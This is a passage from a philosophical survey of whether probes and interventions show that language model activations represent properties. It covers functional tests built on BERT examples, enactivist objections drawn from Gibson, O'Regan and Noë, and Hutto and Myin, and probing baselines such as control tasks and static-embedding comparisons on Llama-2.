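Harding turns the functional account into tests for language models. Like Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, she splits a network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations h, and a downstream part. She defines a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She proposes that the activations represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations can misrepresent Z. She regards these criteria as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a complete definition.

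The test for information is a successful probe. If L is the probe's average loss on held-out inputs, measured as cross-entropy, then

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A low loss therefore guarantees that the activations contain a certain amount of information about the property, but they may contain just as much when the loss is high.

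The test for use is an ablation of a demanding kind. The aim is to remove the information about Z as the downstream part reads it, but we don't know how the downstream part reads it. Harding's solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for the ways it might. The stand-ins must predict Z well and must not be able to compute things that the downstream part couldn't. An intervention a counts as ablating Z only if it makes every such probe g less certain:

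H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

The ablation must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Harding illustrates why with the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where the language model BERT prefers "waves" to "wave" to fill the gap. Suppose we scramble the information in BERT's activations about whether each noun is singular or plural, and the preference disappears. If the same intervention also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, we can't tell which loss caused the change. If an ablation meets both conditions and the output gets worse, the system was using the information.

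To test for misrepresentation, the researcher edits the activations to make the probes' predictions more accurate and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone proposes this happens because BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher edits the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether BERT assigns a higher probability to "grammatical".

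In the junction network, h2 passes the test for information about rain but fails the test for use. Unit h1 is harder to test because it has only two values. Any change to what it indicates about rain also changes what it indicates about the light, so no intervention can meet the requirement to leave other properties alone. If we waive that requirement, the test for misrepresentation still distinguishes the two readings. In a dry scene with a red light, "correcting" h1 for rain means setting it to 0, which makes the output wrong if the task is to report the light but right if the task is to run the wipers.

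Real interventions only approximate these conditions. Nobody can train a probe for every property that an edit might disturb, so Harding suggests controlling for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation, and comparing each edit with random edits of the same size. She also applies the conditions to iterative null space projection, a popular method that trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until linear probes fail. The method may remove too little, since nonlinear probes can still recover the property afterwards, and it may also remove information about other properties, whose directions can overlap with the deleted ones.

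### Two verdicts on language models

Yetman asks whether language models process representations or merely look up stored responses. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman thinks these four conditions are jointly sufficient but doesn't commit to their being necessary.

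Yetman's account deliberately has no condition about misrepresentation. A driver who holds a good map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other kind of road. Yetman concludes that accuracy doesn't by itself explain success, and that inaccuracy doesn't by itself explain failure. This is true, and it counts against Harding's test, which would miss the errors in the highway driver's map because correcting them would not improve the driver's performance. It doesn't count against her criterion, which only requires that a state be able to misrepresent, as that map does.

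Yetman concludes that representations drive some of what language models do. Part of the evidence comes from how models generalize. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical color codes with color names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when they rotated the whole color space, which made every individual pairing new but preserved the relations between colors, and 13% when they shuffled the pairings at random. A table of stored pairs can't explain these results. But Yetman also insists that no behavior proves that a system has representations, because it might succeed through brute force or a lucky rule of thumb. Yetman therefore relies mainly on Othello-GPT, where probes provide evidence for information and exploitability,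 and edits provide evidence for the other two conditions.

Yetman argues that if a simple probe can read the information, then a large network surely can as well. This step from decodable to exploitable is open to question. Ritchie and colleagues reject it for the brain, where they argue that decoding cannot even show that information is usable. The disagreement partly depends on what "can" means. The network as it stands cannot read h2, but it could learn to if we added a connection and trained it further. Only what the network can read as it stands helps to explain its present behavior, and establishing that takes an intervention.

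Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They collect conditions from rival theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet each one. Probes show that a model's activations carry information, and editing the activations shows that they have effects. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Othello-GPT and the map in Llama-2, among other results, as evidence that models can reason about the world, and the color experiments as evidence that a model's internal structure mirrors the structure of what it represents. In their argument, training takes the place of natural selection. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

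This survey is weakened by drawing its evidence from different systems. Most of the causal evidence comes from Othello-GPT, which has never processed language. The color experiments examined a model's answers but not its activations. On a theory like Shea's, a single state has to carry the information, contribute to success and owe its role to training, all with respect to the same content. Goldstein and Levinstein show that networks of this type can meet each condition, but not that any one state in ChatGPT meets them all.

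### Who or what is the consumer?

Millikan's theory works best when the consumer has its own function. A toad's stomach needs food regardless of what happens in its visual system. In a transformer, one training objective shapes all the layers together, and no layer has a separate standard of success. Harding counts everything after the chosen layer as the consumer, but this makes the answer depend on where we divide the network. If one layer uses a state and a later layer cancels the effect, the state is used but doesn't affect the output. Harding suggests evaluating an intervention by its effect on each later layer's provisional prediction, which at least makes the choice explicit.

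Sometimes researchers can identify a smaller consumer. Each rule-matching unit in Othello-GPT raises the probability of a particular move. That move is legal only if the board meets certain conditions, so the states that feed the unit plausibly represent that those conditions hold. Few states in large language models have consumers that researchers understand so well.

### Does training supply functions?

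Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for a network what natural selection does for an animal, because changes to the weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, just as traits that improve fitness do. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas training adjusts weights in a direction that reduces error, but they see no reason this difference should matter to a theory of function. That seems right, and Dretske's theory doesn't require the comparison with evolution, since he appeals to learning.

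It is harder to determine what function training gave a particular state. Networks go through several phases of training with different objectives, and Harding adds that people also use models for tasks that no phase targeted. Training, like evolution, can also produce by-products. Evolution selected the heart for pumping blood, for example, and its thumping sound was a side effect. Even if training succeeded as a whole, a given state may not have contributed to that success.

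Critics who describe language models as "stochastic parrots" say that training for next-word prediction can only produce states whose function is to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model may predict words by tracking the world, and that its states could then have the function of tracking the world too. This reply is sound, but it shows only that such states are possible, so the function of any particular state is an empirical question.

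On a theory that derives a state's function from its history, experiments on a finished network can't establish that function without some information about how the network came about. Two networks could have identical weights even if one was trained and the other came from an extremely lucky draw of random numbers. Every probe and every intervention would give the same results on both, but on this theory only the trained network represents anything.

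Researchers can study training directly, though. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Neel Nanda and others on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network first memorized the training examples and did poorly on new ones. Later it developed a general method that maps numbers onto a circle. It became accurate on new examples and lost the memorized answers. These observations connect a particular mechanism with the improvement it brought, and a claim about function requires that kind of fact.

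### How finely does use fix content?

Functional theories also disagree about what the frog's prey detector represents. On Millikan's approach, it represents something like "food", because the consumer needs food. Karen Neander, who also derives content from evolved functions, holds that the similar state in toads represents small, dark, moving things, because its function is to respond to them. The two theories disagree about whether a toad that snaps at a pellet has made a perceptual mistake, and no further experiment on the toad would settle the disagreement.

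How a network uses a state can sometimes show what the state represents when the information it carries fits more than one description. Given whose turn it is, Othello-GPT's activations carry the same information whether we describe the discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs". But adding the direction for "mine" has a similar effect on the next move whichever color is to play, so later layers use the state as a record of which discs are "mine".

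The way a network uses a state can't show which of two properties the state represents if the two always occur together on the task. In normal games, a square holds one of "my" discs exactly when the sequence of moves is of a type that leaves one of my discs there. The first description is about a board and the second is about text, but they explain the network's success equally well. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent text or the world beyond it, and leaves open what determines a state's content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists the candidates as the state's relations to inputs, to outputs, to training examples and to other internal states. These relations can imply different contents for the same state.

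Properties that merely tend to occur together also make it hard to tell which one a network represents, but researchers can test cases where they separate. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of the language model LLaMA to tell true statements from false ones, with accuracies between 72% and 97%. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original data. When an experimenter can't vary one property without the other, Harding is willing to say that it is genuinely indeterminate which of them the network represents.

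Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks philosophers worry about this too much. Engineers describe a circuit as computing with 1s and 0s because this lets them use a logical model to understand what causes what in the wires. Archaeologists describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical events, in terms of the sun and moon for the same reason. Richmond argues that such descriptions help scientists find and apply good models of a system's causes, whether or not the system meets a philosopher's definition of representation. If he is right, the choice between "my disc" and "a sequence that leaves my disc there" may not matter to science. But his account doesn't justify inferring representation from probing alone, because a causal model has to fit the system's actual causes, and h2 has no effects for a model to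 describe.

### What a probe and a patching experiment can contribute

On the functional view, a probe can find a candidate representation, and a deliberately weak probe can identify the layers where the information is easiest to extract, so that a researcher knows where to intervene. Probes also help define the intervention, because Harding's tests need them to check that an edit changed the intended property and left others unchanged. Yetman points out that the failure of many different probes is fairly strong evidence that the information is missing.

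Activation patching provides evidence of use. If the output changes as we would expect from the proposed content, the copied state plays some part in producing it. If nothing changes, the state might still play a part, because another mechanism could produce the same output without it. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment, where preventing only one would not have saved the house. In a network, we can repeat the event and remove the causes one at a time and then together.

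Patching is less suited to showing that a network has misrepresented a property. Harding points out that a patch makes the network represent the property as it did on another input, which may not be how it should have represented it on this one. Suppose we try to fix BERT's judgment about John's waltzes by copying in its state for "waltzes" from "She teaches waltzes". If the judgment improves, BERT may have mistaken the noun for a verb in the original sentence. But this explanation assumes that BERT represented the word as a noun in the second sentence, and we would need a probe to check that.

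## The enactive view: perception as action rather than inner description

Functional accounts differ over which internal states count as representations, but they generally assume that animals find their way around partly by representing the world. Enactivists question that assumption. They think that perceiving and thinking consist in skilled interaction with an environment, which we can often explain without supposing that anything inside the animal represents that environment. If they are right, a researcher who decodes a feature of the world from a brain or a network may have found activity that correlates with the feature without representing it.

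### Organisms and what matters to them

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enactive" in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. They rejected the idea that a ready-made mind builds an internal copy of a ready-made world. Thompson restates their main ideas in *Sensorimotor subjectivity* (2005). Living beings actively produce and maintain themselves, and in doing so they bring about the world they deal with. The nervous system likewise maintains its own patterns of activity, and creates meaning instead of processing information as a computer does. Cognition is a form of embodied action, because its structures emerge from recurring patterns of perceiving and moving.

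The model case is a living cell. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau, 2009) describes a membrane that encloses a catalyst. Raw material passes through the membrane, and the catalyst turns it into components that repair any holes in the membrane. Enactivists call this self-production autopoiesis. Some substances help the process continue and others disrupt it, so things in the cell's surroundings are good or bad for the cell, whatever an observer thinks of them.

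Functional accounts also use standards of success, but they use them to work out what particular internal states represent. Enactivists apply the standard to how an organism interacts with its surroundings. On their view, sugar can be good for a cell even if no state inside the cell represents sugar.

### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson developed a related view of perception before anyone called it enactive. In *The Theory of Affordances*, he coined the noun "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface that is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high affords sitting. What is knee-high for an adult isn't knee-high for a child, so we have to measure the surface relative to a particular body. Similarly, a person can grasp a five-inch cube with one hand but not a ten-inch one.

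Gibson claimed that we normally perceive these possibilities for action rather than qualities such as size and color, and that the light reaching our eyes contains enough information for us to do so directly. But he didn't think affordances exist only in the mind, since a postbox affords mailing letters whether or not we have a letter to mail. He also insisted that the environment exists independently of the organism, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisms bring forth their own worlds.

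James Gibson explained perceptual errors as inappropriate actions that result from misleading light, without appealing to false internal states. People sometimes walk into a closed glass door because the light reaching them has much the same structure as it would if the doorway were open. Babies often refuse to crawl across a sheet of glass over a drop, although it would support them, because the light still indicates a drop.

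A functionalist would say that the person at the door is in a state whose function is to guide people through openings, and that the state is false because there is no opening. The two explanations are equally good when the light causes the mistake. But if two people approach the same door in the same light and only the tired one walks into it, the explanation must mention some difference between them. Gibson could answer that the tired person failed to pick up the available information. We would then need to explain how people pick up information, and that explanation seems likely to involve internal states.

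Affordances also make it harder to interpret a probe. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to read the height of a seat, in centimeters, from an adult's brain activity. Because the adult's legs don't change length, height in centimeters is a constant multiple of height relative to the legs. The probe would do equally well whichever of the two the activity encoded. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to change the person's body, for instance by putting them on stilts.

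### Seeing a whole tomato

When we look at a tomato, only its front reflects light into our eyes, but the tomato looks whole and round. A functionalist might say that the visual system forms a state that represents the complete shape and uses this state to guide the hand. If someone has cut away the back, the state is false.

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, propose instead that seeing is a way of exploring the environment. It depends on practical mastery of what they call sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensations change when we move. If we move our head to the left while looking at a tomato, a hidden part of it comes into view and another part disappears. If we blink, the whole tomato disappears. A pitcher looks different from a bottle partly because we know how to make its handle vanish behind its body. We don't have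 the impression of seeing things behind our backs, even when we know they are there, because blinking or moving our eyes doesn't change our sensations of them.

Their most interesting argument concerns a straight line. If we look at the middle of a very long horizontal line and then move our eyes upward, the pattern of activity in the retina and cortex changes shape. But if we move our eyes along the line, the same receptors are stimulated and the activity stays the same. This would be true even if someone had scrambled all the connections in the optic nerve. The brain could therefore detect straightness from how its activity responds to eye movements, without knowing which pattern stands for which shape. A linear probe trained on snapshots of the activity before the scrambling would fail afterwards, while the test based on movement would still work.

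This shows that a system can obtain information about a shape without first producing a pattern that a fixed decoder could read. But the system may still need representations. Something has to compare the activity before and after the movement, and if the result guides behavior, a functionalist can say that it represents straightness.

O'Regan and Noë also cite an experiment in which people learned to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, each of which disappeared as soon as they moved their eyes. Learning took hundreds of trials, and people often failed to recognize a symbol shown half a degree from where they had learned it. Other measurements cast doubt on the idea that the brain combines successive glimpses into one detailed image. This would require a signal of where the eyes are pointing, but the brain's signal can mistime the start of an eye movement by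 as much as 200 milliseconds and becomes accurate only about a second after the movement ends.

However, people can detect an animal in a photograph shown too briefly for them to move their eyes. O'Regan and Noë reply that people may recognize familiar things from a few distinctive features, and that this isn't seeing in the normal sense. This reply preserves their definition of seeing, but it means accepting that vision can do something useful without movement. They also don't present the experiments as a direct test of their framework. The results are good evidence against a detailed internal picture of the scene, but much weaker evidence against sparser states, such as one that records where the tomato is.

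O'Regan and Noë largely agree with functionalists about decoding. They accept that maps in the visual cortex contain information about the world, but deny that the existence of these maps explains seeing. They compare vision to the guidance system of a missile that follows an airplane. When the missile turns left, the image of the airplane shifts right, and a working system adjusts to such changes. In a broken system, the camera still registers the airplane but the missile can't use the information properly, much as the junction network made no use of unit h2. Functionalists try to explain proper use by assigning functions to particular internal states, whereas O'Regan and Noë explain it by the way the whole system, including its movements, fits the laws that govern its input.

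### Catching a ball

A fielder can run to catch a high ball without knowing where it will land. The catch therefore doesn't require the process described by the obvious representational explanation, in which the fielder's brain estimates the ball's speed and direction, computes where it will land and then sends the fielder there.

Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, so that tan α is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose that the ball stays in the air for a time T, moves horizontally at speed v and meets no air resistance. Its height at time t is (g/2)t(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder is standing where the ball will come down, the remaining horizontal distance is v(T − t), and therefore

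tan α = gt/(2v).

This grows at a constant rate. For a fielder standing anywhere else along the ball's path, the rate changes. The table gives tan α for a ball that is in the air for 4 seconds and has a horizontal speed of 20 meters per second, with g rounded to 10.

| The fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ball will land | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
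| 20 meters too far back | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 20 meters too far forward | 0.38 | 1.00 | The ball is directly overhead |

The fielder can therefore run forward when the growth of tan α slows and backward when it speeds up. If the fielder keeps tan α equal to ct for some constant c, the horizontal distance to the ball is its height divided by ct. That distance shrinks to zero as the height does, so the fielder meets the ball as it comes down. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, so the rule works even in a headwind, provided the fielder can run fast enough.

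The two explanations predict different ways of running. Someone who had computed the landing point could sprint there and wait, but someone following the rule will usually arrive at the same time as the ball.

Even if fielders follow the rule, something in their brains has to register whether the growth is speeding up. On Millikan's theory, this state represents something like "the ball will land behind you", since running backward leads to a catch only if that is true. The rule eliminates the need to compute a landing point, but whether it also eliminates representation depends on what counts as a representation.

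### Robots that consult the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on similar principles. He objected to robots that first construct a central model of their surroundings and then plan with it. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, because the world itself holds the most detailed and up-to-date information and a robot can look again.

Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, cites Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from offices, as proof that complex behavior doesn't require an inner representation of the world. One process moved Herbert's hand until a can was between the fingers. Another closed the fingers whenever something interrupted a beam of light between them. The first process didn't need to send the second a message about the can, because the can itself interrupted the beam.

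Herbert is strong evidence that useful behavior doesn't require a central model. But the sensor's state carried information about the can and made the fingers close at the right time. On Ramsey's theory, that state was only a relay. On Millikan's, it could represent a graspable object, provided that Herbert's design gave the grasping process a function. Neumann's claim of "no inner representation" is therefore too strong unless we accept a demanding definition of representation.

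Brooks seems to have objected to a particular kind of representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his work that shares the title of his best-known paper, quotes him as saying that traditional AI expected an objective model of the world, with separate entities that the system identifies and tracks over time. It also quotes his complaint that critics often thought the earlier paper advocated no representation at all.

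### The hard problem of content

Enactivists disagree about how much representation to give up. Alva Noë keeps the notion of content, arguing in *Precis of Action in perception* (2006) that perceptual experience has content because of the perceiver's skillful activity. Daniel Hutto finds this kind of view too conservative. In *Knowing What?*, he objects that the sensorimotor account describes practical mastery partly in terms of the perceiver's expectations. An expectation about what the back of a tomato will look like seems to be a representation of it, so the account still relies on representation.

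In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds, including those involved in most human perception, have no content at all. Only creatures with considerable conceptual abilities, which depend on public language, have states with content. Their main argument is the "hard problem of content", which we can set out as follows:

1. A state has content only if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate.
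2. A scientific explanation of basic minds may use only natural ingredients.
3. The natural ingredient that theories of content usually start from is information in the sense of covariation. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, for example.
4. Covariation is not content. The rings make no claim about the tree's age, and they can't be mistaken about it.
5. Adding biological functions to covariation doesn't produce content either.

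If all of this is true, nobody has explained in natural terms how a basic mind could have content, and Hutto and Myin conclude that we should stop assuming that basic minds have content. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, considers the core of the argument to be the fourth premise, that covariation is scientifically respectable but doesn't constitute content.

Functionalists can accept the first four premises, so the dispute is about the fifth. They insisted on the fourth themselves when they denied that a map of Toronto represents the printer's stock of ink. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, therefore replies that philosophers solved the problem long ago with theories that don't rely on covariation alone.

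In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain examine that premise as it applies to theories like Millikan's. They show that the objection sets two requirements. The state must be capable of being true or false, and it must be intensional, which means that it presents its object in one way rather than another. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is. Mann and Pain show that the objection succeeds only if such theories have to meet both requirements and fail to.

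A radical enactivist might say that having a function makes success and failure possible, but not truth and falsity. A heart that stops pumping has failed without representing anything falsely. But if a fielder runs backward for a ball that will land in front of them, the action fails because an internal state didn't match the ball's path. Functionalists can reasonably count that mismatch as falsity, since it explains the failure the way a false belief would.

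Functional theories have more trouble with intensionality. As we saw with the frog's prey detector, functions don't clearly determine whether a state represents its object as food or as something small and dark. But probably not every representation has to be so specific. A fuel gauge can be wrong even if nothing determines whether its content is "half full" or "twenty liters left".

Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of holding basic minds to a stricter standard than language. If natural ingredients can't give content to a state in an animal's brain, it is unclear how they could give content to sentences, which people produce and understand with brains made of the same ingredients. Hutto and Myin appeal to public language, but they must then explain how shared practices can give content when functions can't. Miłkowski thinks that, to be consistent, they must either accept representations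 in basic minds or deny that language has meaning.

I think the fifth premise remains unproven, but the hard problem raises a good question about explanation. Once we have explained how the fielder's internal state varies with the ball's path and controls the legs, it isn't obvious what we add by saying that the state is about the ball. Functionalists answer that content explains why the same state leads to a catch in one case and a miss in another. That answer is more convincing for states that a system combines flexibly than for a single signal that controls the legs.

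### Representations tied to action

The philosopher Andy Clark accepts much of what enactivists say about action but still thinks the mind uses internal representations. He argues that many of these are action-oriented, meaning that they describe a situation in terms of what to do in it. One of his examples is a robot that Maja Matarić built to explore corridors. It stored each landmark as a combination of its own motion and its sensor readings, such as moving forward with a wall close on either side. The stored landmarks directed the robot's movements directly, so it needed no separate planner to work out a route from the map.

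Clark judges an internal model by how well it helps the organism deal with the world, not by how closely it resembles the world. But he sees no way to explain how a brain coordinates its actions with hidden causes without describing the brain as having such models. At higher levels, the models may track things as abstract as elections and promises.

Ruth Millikan discusses a similar kind of state, which describes and directs at the same time. She calls it a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat it. A chick can respond to the call without first learning a fact and then deciding what to do about it. The fielder's internal state also fits this pattern, since its content is something like "the ball will land behind you, so run back."

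These are functional accounts that restrict what the states are about. A functionalist can agree that some states fit the restriction and ask how many do. A state that serves only to make a hand close is best described in terms of grasping. But suppose a person uses the same internal state to reach for a tomato, to tell someone else where it is and to remember its location for later. The description "the tomato is on the left" captures what the state contributes to all three uses, which no single action does. The number and variety of a state's uses are therefore evidence about whether its content is tied to action.

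### What this means for probes

Radical enactivists can accept that the linear probe for latitude in Llama-2 is accurate, and even that changing the decoded value changes the model's answers, but they will still deny that the activations are about latitude. On their view, the content comes from the researcher, who chose the label "latitude" and belongs to a community that gives the word its meaning by measuring and discussing latitudes. They think the network has only activity that covaries with places and affects its output.

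No experiment on the network could refute the radical view, because interventions provide evidence about causes, and the dispute is about whether causes and functions ever amount to content. The view is therefore of little help in choosing between hypotheses about how a network works. But it suggests a cautious way to report results. Researchers can say that a linear probe decodes latitude from one layer, and that changing that layer in a particular way has a particular effect on the output, without saying anything that a proponent of the radical view would reject.

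The moderate view implies that we should describe a network's states by the outputs they prepare, and that a successful probe may make a state look more descriptive than it is. If a fielder always starts in the same place, the state that registers whether the growth of tan α is speeding up carries information about where the ball will land, because a ball that lands behind the fielder has traveled farther than one that lands in front. A probe could estimate the landing point from that state, but the fielder uses it only to decide which way to run. If the starting place varied, the same state would occur with many different landing points.

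Consider a network that predicts moves in a board game. Because its outputs are moves, a moderate enactivist might suspect that its apparent representation of the board is really a set of states that prepare the permitted moves. Later sections examine tests of this. To be informative, the claim must be that these states ignore distinctions in the world that don't matter for what the network does next. Any state that a network uses affects its output in some way, so if affecting the output were enough, every representation it uses would count as action-oriented.

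### Whether the networks act at all

All this assumes that enactive ideas apply to artificial networks, and many enactivists doubt that they do. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, compare current AI with four enactive conditions: continual experience of an environment, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. They conclude that mainstream AI, including language models, largely neglects all four. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions, comes closer to meeting them but still falls short.

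Their discussion of autonomy separates whether a system evaluates its own behavior from where the standard of success comes from.

| System | How it evaluates its behavior | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning and language models | It doesn't, without outside signals | Human labels or human text |
| Classical planning | By checking whether fixed conditions hold | Goals specified in advance |
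| Control systems | By continually measuring the distance to a target | A target specified in advance |
| Reinforcement learning | By the rewards that follow over time | A reward function specified from outside |
| Living organisms, on the enactive view | By how their interactions go as they act | Their need to maintain themselves |

The entry for language models is too simple. Developers also train many of these models with reinforcement learning, so they belong partly in that row. But this training doesn't give the models a standard of their own, since the rewards still come from outside. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that they haven't yet made their conditions testable. They leave open, for example, whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied or only a robot does.

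They also repeat an argument by Goddu, Noë and Thompson about a system that has learned the sequence of traffic lights. It can predict that red follows yellow, but if the light breaks, it can't do anything about it, because it never learned how to change the sequence. This may describe many systems well, but the experiments on Othello-GPT suggest that predictive training can sometimes achieve more. When researchers edited the network's activations to correspond to boards that no legal game can produce, its predictions still largely followed the rules. But the researchers made those changes, and the network didn't repair or explore anything, so the result doesn't show that it could act when a pattern breaks.

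Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann similarly argue in *Large Models of What?* that language is an activity rather than a complete object that data could capture. People take part in it with their bodies and with others, and they have something at stake. Birhane and McGann find these features missing from language models and conclude that the models are not linguistic agents in the way that humans are.

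Other writers in the enactive tradition disagree about whether machines could have experience. De Loor and colleagues consider first-hand experience inaccessible to machines, if not an absurd idea for them. O'Regan and Noë allow that a machine could have visual awareness if it mastered the relevant contingencies and used that mastery in thought and planning. By their standard, much depends on whether a system's outputs affect its inputs. A language model's outputs don't affect its inputs while it trains on recorded text, because the next word comes from the recording whatever the model predicted. But when it generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, which gives it at least a rudimentary feedback loop.

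If enactivists conclude that a network neither perceives nor acts, their theory of perception doesn't apply to it. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't explain why editing a few activations in Othello-GPT systematically changes the predicted moves. It also doesn't show that the activations represent nothing, since a paper map neither perceives nor acts and still represents a city to the people who use it. A radical enactivist can reply that the map gets its content from those people, and that activations likewise have content only for the researchers who interpret them. But that reply rests on the hard problem of content, and the network's lack of a body doesn't strengthen it.

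The moderate claim about content doesn't require the network to have a mind. Matarić's robot wasn't alive, but it could store corridors in terms of its own movements. We can likewise ask whether Othello-GPT distinguishes between two boards that permit the same next moves.

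## Does a decoder find more than the input already gives away?

Functionalists and enactivists disagree about what a state must do to represent something, but both can accept a probe's score as a fact about the network if it is compared with how well the input alone predicts the decoded property. The comparison is needed because the property may be easy to predict from the input. For example, a probe might place "San Miguel" in Latin America only because many places with Spanish names are there, in which case the network would have done little more than pass the name along.

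Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the point in its most general form. They start from the rule that processing never adds information about the world:

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

Here T is the property, R the activations and S the input sentence. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the two sides are equal. An ideal decoder could give a city's location from its name alone. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that, in this sense, probing may not be well-founded.

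Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that researchers should measure how easily a decoder can extract a property, rather than how much information the activations carry about it. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text helps a reader who lacks the key. To measure how much easier a network makes it to extract a property, a researcher has to specify which decoders are allowed and what to compare the activations with.

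### Random labels, untrained networks and added baselines

A probe also has its own weights, and with enough of them it can learn the task from its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to measure this danger. Their probes sorted words into 45 grammatical categories using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing words, so they defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

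A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's extra 0.1 points on the real labels is no reason to think it found more in the activations.

Later work showed that the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control on a model with random weights, the probes became much worse at learning the random labels, because memorizing a label for each word requires activations that identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between extracting a property from activations and learning the task, so they think researchers should use the best probe they can train. That follows if the aim is to estimate how much information the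 activations contain about the property, but not if it is to find out what the network has made easy to extract.

Researchers still adapt control tasks to test particular concerns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns the same random label to all activations at a given position in a text, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone.

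Another early remedy was to probe an untrained network, as the Othello and chess studies later did. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports that, in earlier work, untrained networks had beaten many trained ones on several tasks, including recovering which words a sentence contains. *No Training Required* (2019) passed trained word vectors through random networks and got surprisingly good sentence representations. Probing an untrained network shows how much of the input the architecture preserves. But if the network's word vectors are random too, this comparison can't show how much of a probe's success comes from ordinary associations between words.

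Comparing a probe on a layer's activations with a probe on word vectors can miss information that the layer adds. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on the word alone, because most words aren't ambiguous. Conditional probing solves this by training one probe on the word vectors and another on the word vectors together with the activations. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the activations add. Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, where information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. They found that only information already in the word vectors faded.

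### Places and dates from word associations

Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world in Llama-2 raised the same doubt on a larger scale. Texts about neighboring places share vocabulary for language, culture and weather, and texts about people from the same century share the vocabulary of their time. A linear probe might be picking up these associations. The preprint *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures how much information about place and time these associations carry.

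The baseline is the static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector computed from the words it tends to occur with, so "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Texas. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, then trained linear probes on the names of places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, using their training and test split. On about 7,000 held-out names of each kind, probes on three sets of embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and the death years of historical figures with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. The published scores for Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in its family, are 0.88 and 0.79, and Barenholtz's own probes on that model came within about 0.01 of both.

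Simple word associations therefore account for about half the variance, and the transformer clearly does better. Its advantage must come from its later layers rather than from better word vectors. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's word vectors before any layer had processed them, R² was 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death.

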